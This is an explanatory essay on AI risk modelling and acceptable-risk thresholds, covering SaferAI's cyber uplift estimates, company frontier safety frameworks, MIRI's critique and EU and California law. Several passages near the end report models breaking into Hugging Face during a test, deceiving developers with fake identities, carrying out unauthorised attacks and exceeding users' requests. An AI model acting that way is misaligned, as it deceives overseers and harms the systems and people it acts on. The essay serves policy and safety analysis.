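The team fitted a probability distribution to each estimate, drew 100,000 random samples and calculated the total for each. Every sample took all its factors from the same expert, to preserve any consistent optimism in that expert's estimates. The results below are for the ransomware scenario and use the language model's estimates.

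| Quantity | Level of AI | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that an attack succeeds | Late 2025 | 0.4% | 1.6% | 15% |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | Solves the hardest chosen tasks | 1.3% | 4.4% | 18% |
| Expected yearly damage | Late 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| Expected yearly damage | Solves the hardest chosen tasks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

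The top of the damage range is about 200 times the bottom for the AI of late 2025, and about 100 times for the more capable AI. The crime is common and has years of records, so the range for a rarer attack would presumably be wider.

The $103 million figure for the AI of late 2025 is close to the $102 million baseline, but the two aren't directly comparable. The baseline is a product of best guesses, whereas the $103 million is the peak of a lopsided distribution whose average is probably much higher. When the team compares averages, the AI of late 2025 raises the risk in seven of the nine scenarios, and the more capable AI raises it further. No single factor explains the increase across the scenarios.

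In the other two scenarios, espionage by top-level states and ransomware against large companies, AI seemed to lower the risk. This was partly because the language model predicted that AI tools would get in the way of skilled attackers. The rest was an artefact of how it set its ranges. Suppose the baseline number of attackers is most likely 10 but could be anything from 1 to 40. The team's formula for the average, (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6, gives 13.5. If the estimator then keeps the best guess of 10 but narrows the range to between 5 and 15, the average falls to 10, a drop of about a quarter with no change in the most likely number of attackers.

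The language model probably understated the risk in other ways too. For quantities such as the number of attackers, its estimates were up to 70% below those of the experts. In the one scenario that both covered, the experts expected much larger increases in total risk, in some cases more than ten times as large. But one expert, apparently without noticing, gave a figure for AI-assisted attackers that was a third of the baseline.

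The ranges in the table also express uncertainty about the average yearly damage, not variation from year to year, so $1.7 billion is a high estimate of the average rather than the cost of a terrible year. The team acknowledges that experts find it hard to include rare, enormous losses in an average, and that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a given amount. The uplift model has the same gap, and filling it would take a separate model of the worst cases.

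A developer couldn't use these figures directly in a safety case, and the team advises against using the exact numbers for decisions. The models assume that criminals have full access to the AI with no safeguards, and that defenders don't improve. The team suggests adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards, which is roughly what Clymer and colleagues measure. The nine totals also don't add up to the whole cyber risk from an AI model, because the team narrowed each scenario to make it easier to estimate.

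### Bands instead of exact probabilities

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) ask assessors to place the likelihood and severity of each harm in broad bands, for example an order of magnitude wide, because there are too few past failures to support an exact figure for a new or very rare event.

Engineers in nuclear power and aerospace use probabilistic risk assessment to work out how failures of individual parts could combine into an accident. Wisakanto and colleagues see two obstacles to doing the same for AI. Neural networks are hard to break into parts with known failure rates, and an AI system may fail in ways nobody listed. They compare the task to assessing a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

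Their method therefore puts more effort into finding the risks. Assessors work through a list of a system's aspects under four headings: its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, what it has access to, and the parts of society it could affect. They trace paths forwards from each aspect to possible harms and backwards from harms to the aspects that would enable them. They write down their assumptions and estimate the bands, and a workbook compiles everything into a report card. SaferAI's team instead studied nine well-understood attacks closely, so the two methods would probably work best together.

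Probability bands show how uncertain each estimate is, but the uncertainty grows when an assessor multiplies them. If a disaster takes three steps, and each has a yearly chance of between 1% and 10% given the one before, the overall chance is between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000. The true figure is unlikely to be at either end if the errors in the three estimates are unrelated. But one wrong belief, such as an underestimate of how capable the AI is, could make all three estimates wrong in the same direction.

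Even a range this wide can settle a decision if the limit lies outside it. Wisakanto and colleagues leave the limit to the decision-maker, which is appropriate for an assessment method, but someone still has to set one.

### What the workshop left open

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI tells developers to use state-of-the-art risk modelling but doesn't define it, and researchers haven't agreed on a definition either. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, written by the organisers of a workshop of 22 experts, describes several unsolved problems the experts identified but doesn't try to solve them.

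Incomplete coverage is the limitation that matters most for safety cases. A set of scenarios includes only some of the ways in which an AI could do harm, so the total is effectively a lower bound on the risk. A lower bound above T shows that a system fails, but showing that it passes requires an upper bound. The workshop paper recommends research into how much of the total risk a set of scenarios covers, and notes that coverage is partial even in cybersecurity, which has well-established lists of attacks.

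Another problem is that most current models treat their factors as independent, although an AI that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at the others. Suppose that an attack has five steps and that AI would make each succeed half the time. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds about 3% of the time. If they all succeed or fail together, depending on how capable the AI is, the attack succeeds 50% of the time, 16 times as often. SaferAI's team partly accounts for this by asking how likely each step is to succeed if the previous one did. Modelling every link between factors quickly becomes impractical, because five factors have 10 pairs and ten factors have 45.

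Partly for this reason, participants doubted that more detailed models would be better. Each new step needs data that may not exist, and the extra detail can give a false sense of accuracy. Some preferred simple models that get the order of magnitude right.

Nobody can check the risk models against the catastrophes they are meant to prevent, either. Participants suggested checking parts of them instead. For example, researchers could give volunteers a hacking challenge with and without an AI, then compare the difference in results with the risk model's prediction. But as criminals come to use AI in ways that leave no obvious trace, it gets harder to establish the baseline of what they could do without it. Benchmarks also become less useful, because once an AI solves every task, the score can't distinguish it from a stronger one.

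Using language models as experts would make estimation much cheaper, and some participants were hopeful about it. Others pointed out that this is circular, because the models belong to the same family of systems whose danger they are estimating. They may share those systems' blind spots or, if they become capable enough, have reasons to mislead. SaferAI's *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes tests that mostly check whether a language model's estimates are consistent, for example whether they rise when the attacker is more skilled. These tests are useful, but consistent estimates can still all be too low.

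The paper also compares SaferAI's approach with a proposal by Krystal Jackson and colleagues, which uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of factors in which each factor's probability depends on the factors feeding into it. SaferAI's models are simple networks of this kind. Jackson and colleagues also include defenders, and they calculate the probability that an AI-enabled threat crosses a threshold that matters to a regulator, which is closer to what a risk limit requires than an average harm in dollars. The drawback is complexity, since a yes-or-no factor that depends on ten other yes-or-no factors needs 1,024 separate probabilities. Standard networks also can't represent attackers and defenders who keep reacting to each other.

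Participants broadly agreed that the field should expect to use several models, as climate scientists do. Two models may give damage estimates that differ by a factor of ten and still show the same safeguard reducing the damage most. That helps a company decide how to spend its safety budget, but it doesn't help a board compare the damage with T unless both estimates fall on the same side of it.

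Many of the remaining questions concern institutions. Some participants thought developers should build the basic models and outsiders should test them, and the paper warns against letting the same organisation advise a developer and later audit it. Participants wanted legal protection for people who disclose a dangerous scenario before a fix exists. They liked the idea of a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change that would compare independent models, but noted that governments have put political pressure on that panel and that AI companies would have strong reasons to pressure an AI equivalent.

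The paper adds that thresholds fixed in advance probably require simpler and more repeatable models than exploratory research does. A regulator enforcing T might therefore do better with a cruder model than SaferAI's, as long as it chose the model before any developer had a result to defend.

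## Who has set an acceptable level of risk

A regulator would have to choose the value of a threshold such as T before enforcing it. Goemans and colleagues assume that someone outside the company has already decided how much risk is acceptable, and Feakins and colleagues leave the decision to a "risk owner". So far neither the EU nor California has set a numerical limit on acceptable risk. A comparison of twelve companies' safety policies found none that combines a level of harm with a probability.

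### Why an operator's own limit is too lax

Safety engineers debated who should set acceptable levels of risk before frontier AI existed. Norway lets offshore oil and gas operators set their own acceptance criteria for major accidents. In *Why risk acceptance criteria need to be defined by the authorities and not the industry* (2012), Eirik Abrahamsen and Terje Aven objected that a company bears only part of the losses from a disaster, so the limit that suits it is laxer than the one that suits society.

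Suppose a disaster would cost a company $10 billion and everyone else $90 billion. A safeguard that lowers the yearly chance of the disaster by 0.1 percentage points saves society an expected $100 million a year but saves the company only $10 million. If the safeguard costs $50 million a year, it is worthwhile for society, but the company would lose money by installing it.

The gap widens as the disaster gets bigger, because a company can't lose more than it owns. If a developer worth $1 trillion caused $100 trillion of damage, other people would bear at least 99% of the loss.

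The argument is a little less clear-cut for AI than for oil, because an AI developer also captures only part of the benefits. If a system helped to cure a disease, most of the gain would go to patients, so a company counting only its own profits might be too cautious about small risks. This doesn't justify letting the company set the limit, because whoever sets it has to count the costs and benefits that fall on others. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are best placed to do so.

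Regulators can take years, though, and companies are releasing models now. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the comparison of twelve policies, gives two reasons for companies to write down a limit in the meantime. A company without one still defines acceptable risk through the safeguards it chooses, but outsiders can't easily examine that choice. A written limit also makes it obvious when the company later weakens its standard. However, an interim limit could become permanent. Most regulators seem to copy existing limits, so a lax figure from a leading developer might well end up in law.

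### What the companies have written down

Frontier safety policies are supposed to keep the risks of the most capable models "at an acceptable level", according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. In December 2025, SaferAI's researchers graded twelve of them using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%.

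One group of criteria covers risk tolerance, the most risk a company will accept. The graders looked for a description of the harm the company won't tolerate, a probability for that harm, and a process for setting the tolerance that draws on outside advice and justifies any departure from industry norms. Only three companies scored above 10% on these criteria overall. The table shows those three and Google DeepMind.

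| Company | Harm described in its policy | Score for risk tolerance | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | A list of outcomes to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from scams | 22% | 21% |
| OpenAI | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars | 16% | 33% |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism | 13% | 16% |
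| Google DeepMind | "Severe harm", without a definition | Under 10% | 20% |

Anthropic, which had the best overall score, also got less than 10% for risk tolerance.

OpenAI and xAI had each set a risk threshold that specified how severe the harm would have to be, but not how likely. OpenAI could accept a 1% yearly chance of thousands of deaths, or insist on at most one in ten million, without contradicting its policy.

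The companies can be precise about capabilities. For example, one of OpenAI's thresholds for AI that improves itself is a generational improvement in a model in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. But the graders found no company with a measurable target for safeguards, such as keeping the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) below 1%.

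Google DeepMind went furthest in declining to set a criterion. It described its thresholds for misalignment, where a model's goals differ from its developers', as exploratory and added that "we do not associate them with explicit risk acceptance criteria". The thresholds are therefore not a limit on acceptable risk.

These grades reflect only what companies had published by 2025, so they would miss a figure that a company kept to itself. The scoring also involves judgement, and SaferAI's own researchers had helped to write the framework it used. A company that agreed with Goemans and colleagues that nobody could yet evaluate a numerical threshold would lose marks for acting on that view. But some of the criteria don't require a probability. Any company could ask outsiders how much risk they would tolerate, and the scores for seeking such advice were almost all zero.

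### Thresholds that hide a tolerance

Most of these policies require a specific safeguard if a model has a specific dangerous capability. The company tolerates the risk that remains with that safeguard in place, even if nobody has calculated it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people a year try to carry out a biological attack, each with a 0.01% chance of success. A new model would raise that chance to 1% for anyone it helped, so the company adds filters. If the filters stop 95% of these people from getting help, the model adds about 0.05 successful attacks a year, or one every 20 years. If the filters stop 99.9%, it adds about one every 1,000 years. A policy that only requires "robust" filters could allow either result, although the added risk differs by a factor of 50.

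No company had convincingly shown in advance that its pairs would keep the remaining risk below a stated tolerance. Google DeepMind had the highest score, 50%, because it explained how its security levels related to particular threats.

The tolerated risk can also change while the policy stays the same. If the number of would-be attackers in the example rose from 100 to 1,000, the added risk would rise tenfold, even with the same model capabilities and filters. Ten of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for tracking such changes in the outside world. Ziosi and colleagues raise the same objection to capability thresholds, and add that these thresholds work poorly for harms that performance tests don't reveal, such as harm to fundamental rights.

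### MIRI's challenge

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, published by the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is a blunter criticism. Collman, Rogero (who also co-wrote the method of probability bands with Wisakanto) and Brewer reviewed the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as they stood in early 2025. They found that none of the companies stated how much residual risk it considered acceptable or had a plan for estimating it. They argue that if the companies believe the chance of catastrophe is low enough to justify carrying on, they should publish the numbers so that other people can criticise them.

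They want the policy to point to a process that estimates the risk from known and unknown routes to disaster, before and after safeguards. They don't insist on putting figures in the policy itself, since estimates change. They say the company should add up the estimates and stop if the total exceeds the expected benefits.

Collman and colleagues' most telling example is persuasion. Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive models might be dangerous, but said it didn't yet understand the capability well enough to include it in its commitments. In the same policy, Anthropic promised to make a compelling case that it had not left out any threat that carried substantial risk. They reply that a company could justify leaving persuasion out by arguing that its risk is below some percentage, but not by saying that it doesn't understand the risk.

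The possibility of a missed threat can add more risk than all the threats a company has identified. Suppose a company estimates the yearly risk from all the threats it knows about at 0.1%. If there is also a 10% chance that it has missed one, and a missed threat would carry a 2% yearly risk, the total is about 0.3%, and the company's safety case would leave out two thirds of it.

Collman and colleagues expect critics to attack any risk figures that companies publish, and see that as a benefit. They also think companies leave the figures out deliberately, because an honest estimate of the total risk would look reckless and put off investors. That incentive is real, but a company that sincerely thought it couldn't estimate the total would publish the same policy, so the missing figures don't establish the motive. Collman and colleagues are not neutral, since they believe that disaster is the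 most likely outcome if anyone builds superintelligence at the current level of understanding. A reader who disagrees can still accept their request that each side explain how it reached its conclusions.

Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report probably comes closest to setting an acceptable level of risk, but it covers only one kind of risk and gives its result in words, so a critic can't compare that result with a limit.

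### OpenAI reaches its top threshold

In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the new laws in California and the EU. OpenAI (2026) wrote in the announcement that its older Preparedness Framework remained "the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. The Preparedness Framework sorts models by capability, and its highest level is "Critical".

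In August OpenAI concluded that a model called Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company paused work on Astra and announced that it would rewrite the Preparedness Framework, which it thought no longer fitted the systems it was building. Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first Critical model. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI said that Astra therefore needed stronger safeguards, and released it within the month.

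When the SaferAI researchers read OpenAI's framework in 2025, it committed the company to halting development at the Critical level. The threshold did trigger a pause, but a capability threshold doesn't specify how much risk may remain when work resumes, so outsiders had no limit to check the new safeguards against. A risk acceptance criterion is also supposed to be fixed before the assessment, and OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its rules just as a model approached the strictest of them. The old rules may well have been out of date, as the company said, but if they had included a limit on risk, outsiders could at least have seen whether the new rules changed it.

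OpenAI now runs classifiers on a model's internal activity. The classifiers sample every token (a short piece of text) and aim to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. They use about 20% extra computing power, which is the only new figure Constantin reports. Monitoring wasn't running on the model that broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI had underestimated what that model could do.

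Spending on safeguards gives a rough clue to how a company sees the risk. Suppose monitoring adds $200 million to the cost of a $1 billion training run, and the company values the damage from a catastrophe at $1 trillion. Monitoring is then worth the money if it lowers the chance of a catastrophe by at least 1 in 5,000. But an outsider can't infer the company's beliefs from its spending. A company that thought a catastrophe would be ten times as costly would pay the same amount to lower the chance by 1 in 50,000, and a company might also pay to avoid embarrassment or a lawsuit.

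### The aspirational north star

On 28 September, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, its first guidelines for safety cases covering training. OpenAI now thinks that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. It calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

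A Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes OpenAI's procedure. The documentation must cover the model's alignment training, the isolated environment it runs in and the monitoring. Someone from another team then writes a dissenting report that looks for weaknesses and assesses the risk independently, and the training team must respond. Finally, senior leaders including the head of safety and the chief scientist review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Training also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alarm in time.

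This addresses several of the York engineers' complaints, because the argument begins during development and someone is assigned to challenge it. But these rules specify who can stop a run and let each reviewer decide how much risk is too much.

When a company hasn't stated its risk tolerance, individual vetoes are useful because they set it at the level the strictest reviewer would accept. Suppose three reviewers agree that a run carries a 0.05% risk of catastrophe, but privately would accept 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%. A majority vote would approve the run, but the third reviewer would veto it. The company's tolerance is then 0.01%, but only as long as that person keeps the job. If a replacement would accept 0.1%, the limit becomes ten times higher without anyone changing a rule.

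### The model that missed the bar

On the same day, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company saw high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what users had asked for. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model fell short of company standards, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026).

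OpenAI had not published those standards in any form that would have let an outsider predict the decision or calculate how far the model fell short. The framework that SaferAI graded listed five qualities the company would want to establish in a model that might be misaligned, such as being unable to carry out tasks autonomously. The graders noted that these describe desirable behaviour and contain no measurable thresholds.

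OpenAI explained its decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra by comparing it with its predecessor. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the new model did worse on two evaluations, one about staying within its authorised scope and one about reporting the actions it had taken. That seems a sensible reason to hold a model back, but it makes the previous model the standard. On the day of the announcement, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that in simulations the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, had carried out unauthorised attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models and had created fake identities to deceive software developers.

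Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but thinks the company shouldn't be the one making it. Users were already promising to switch to Anthropic's models, and a competitor might take advantage of the delay. Jackson wants a framework that lets governments assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release. This is Abrahamsen and Aven's argument applied to a real case, with lost customers in place of the cost of a safeguard. A government agency with that power would still need a limit on acceptable risk. Without one, it would be making the same kind of judgement as OpenAI, though with less to gain from a release.

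### Compared with what?

Comparing a model with its predecessor is one way to measure marginal risk, the difference in risk relative to a chosen baseline. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers use baselines including human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's previous model and competitors' models. The cyber template and the misuse model use "uplift" to mean marginal risk measured against a world without the system.

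Judging a new system against existing ones has a precedent in European transport regulation, where the GAMAB principle (from its French initials) requires that a new system introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. This works for a railway with decades of accident records and an acceptable level of safety, but less well when the baseline changes every few months. If each release is allowed to be 10% riskier than the one before, risk can rise almost tenfold over 24 releases even though every release meets the criterion. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic.

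Competitors' practices are a particularly bad baseline. The graders found that Anthropic and OpenAI both had clauses allowing them to judge their safeguards against those of other companies. Anthropic reasoned that if a rival had already developed a dangerous capability with weaker protection, its own model would add little risk, so it might lower its requirements.

That reasoning can be correct at every step and still lead to a bad result. Suppose two companies sell models that are equally useful to terrorists, and the yearly chance of an attack is 1% if at least one of the models is available and zero if neither is. Each company can truthfully say that its model adds no risk, because the other model would be available anyway, yet the two models together account for the whole 1%. A company that withdrew its model alone would lose its customers without making anyone safer, so neither has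 a good reason to go first.

An absolute limit would avoid this problem only if it applied to both companies. The need for a shared limit is a stronger argument for an authority than the argument about who bears the costs, because it holds even for companies that care as much about the public as about their own profits.

### What the EU and California ask for

The EU's AI Act places obligations on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", meaning roughly the most capable ones. They can show that they comply by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, and submitting a safety framework that meets its requirements. The Code requires signatories to describe and justify their acceptance criteria, meaning how they will decide whether each systemic risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. They must also allow a safety margin for uncertainty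 and base the decision to go ahead on the result.

The Code names four risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For these risks, the signatory must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. Adding risk estimates to the tiers is optional. For other risks, the signatory may use a different kind of criterion if tiers are unsuitable.

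The Code requires capability thresholds for the gravest risks but makes risk thresholds optional. The company still chooses how much risk is acceptable, but it must explain its choice. The Code also requires a judgement about overall risk, which improves on the cyber template's assumption that individually acceptable risks add up to an acceptable total. But a company can't add a cyber capability tier to a biological one, so it would need risk estimates, or something like them, to make that judgement properly.

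Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act's obligations are binding, and under the Act's timetable the Commission could start enforcing them in August 2026. Meta, which got SaferAI's highest mark for describing its risk tolerance, refused to sign.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework, including the thresholds they use to decide whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an AI-assisted biological attack. On probability, it requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". OpenAI and xAI also define the harm specifically but leave its likelihood vague.

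The penalties may also discourage developers from setting precise limits. A developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though the SaferAI researchers note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. Prosecutors could test whether a company had kept a promise to hold the yearly chance of catastrophe below 0.1%, but it would be much harder for them to show that another company had broken a promise to keep risk "acceptable", even if that company's models were more dangerous.

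OpenAI has asked for stronger law, but of the same type. In September, Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, called for mandatory "capability-based" national safety regulation in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). Later in the year, OpenAI proposed that all developers should agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and show at each limit that their safeguards are adequate before going further. The exact limits remain open, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary on ai-today.org. Shared rules would help with the problem of the two companies and the terrorists, since neither company would have to act alone, but they would not settle what "adequate" means.

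### Tiers measured in risk

A regulator that wanted to go further could use the risk tiers that Caputo and colleagues recommend in their 2025 memo, each with a required response. The tiers below are invented and apply to the yearly chance that a system causes an event killing 1,000 people.

| Yearly chance | Response |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in 10 million | Release |
| 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000 | Release with monitoring, and reduce the risk where practicable |
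| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Release only to vetted users |
| Above 1 in 1,000 | No release |

Suppose an assessor estimates a system's risk at 1 in 200,000, which puts it in the second band. If ten times as many criminals then used it, the risk would be about 1 in 20,000 and the system would move up to the band for vetted users. A capability tier would stay the same, because the model would be no more capable.

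The safety buffers that Caputo and colleagues recommend would also make the uncertainty in the estimate matter. If the assessor thought the figure could be wrong by a factor of 100, a cautious regulator would treat the system as if the risk were 1 in 2,000, which is still in the third band. If the figure could be wrong by a factor of 1,000, the regulator would rule out release. A developer would then have a commercial reason to make its estimates more accurate, which it doesn't have when the criterion is a word rather than a number.

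Even with tiers like these, the risk is still difficult to estimate, and someone has to set the boundaries between tiers. Ziosi and colleagues list defining acceptance criteria that relate meaningfully to harm as an open problem. They say developers' safety and policy teams, standards bodies, researchers and affected members of the public should work on it. Their list doesn't include regulators, whom Abrahamsen and Aven would put in charge.
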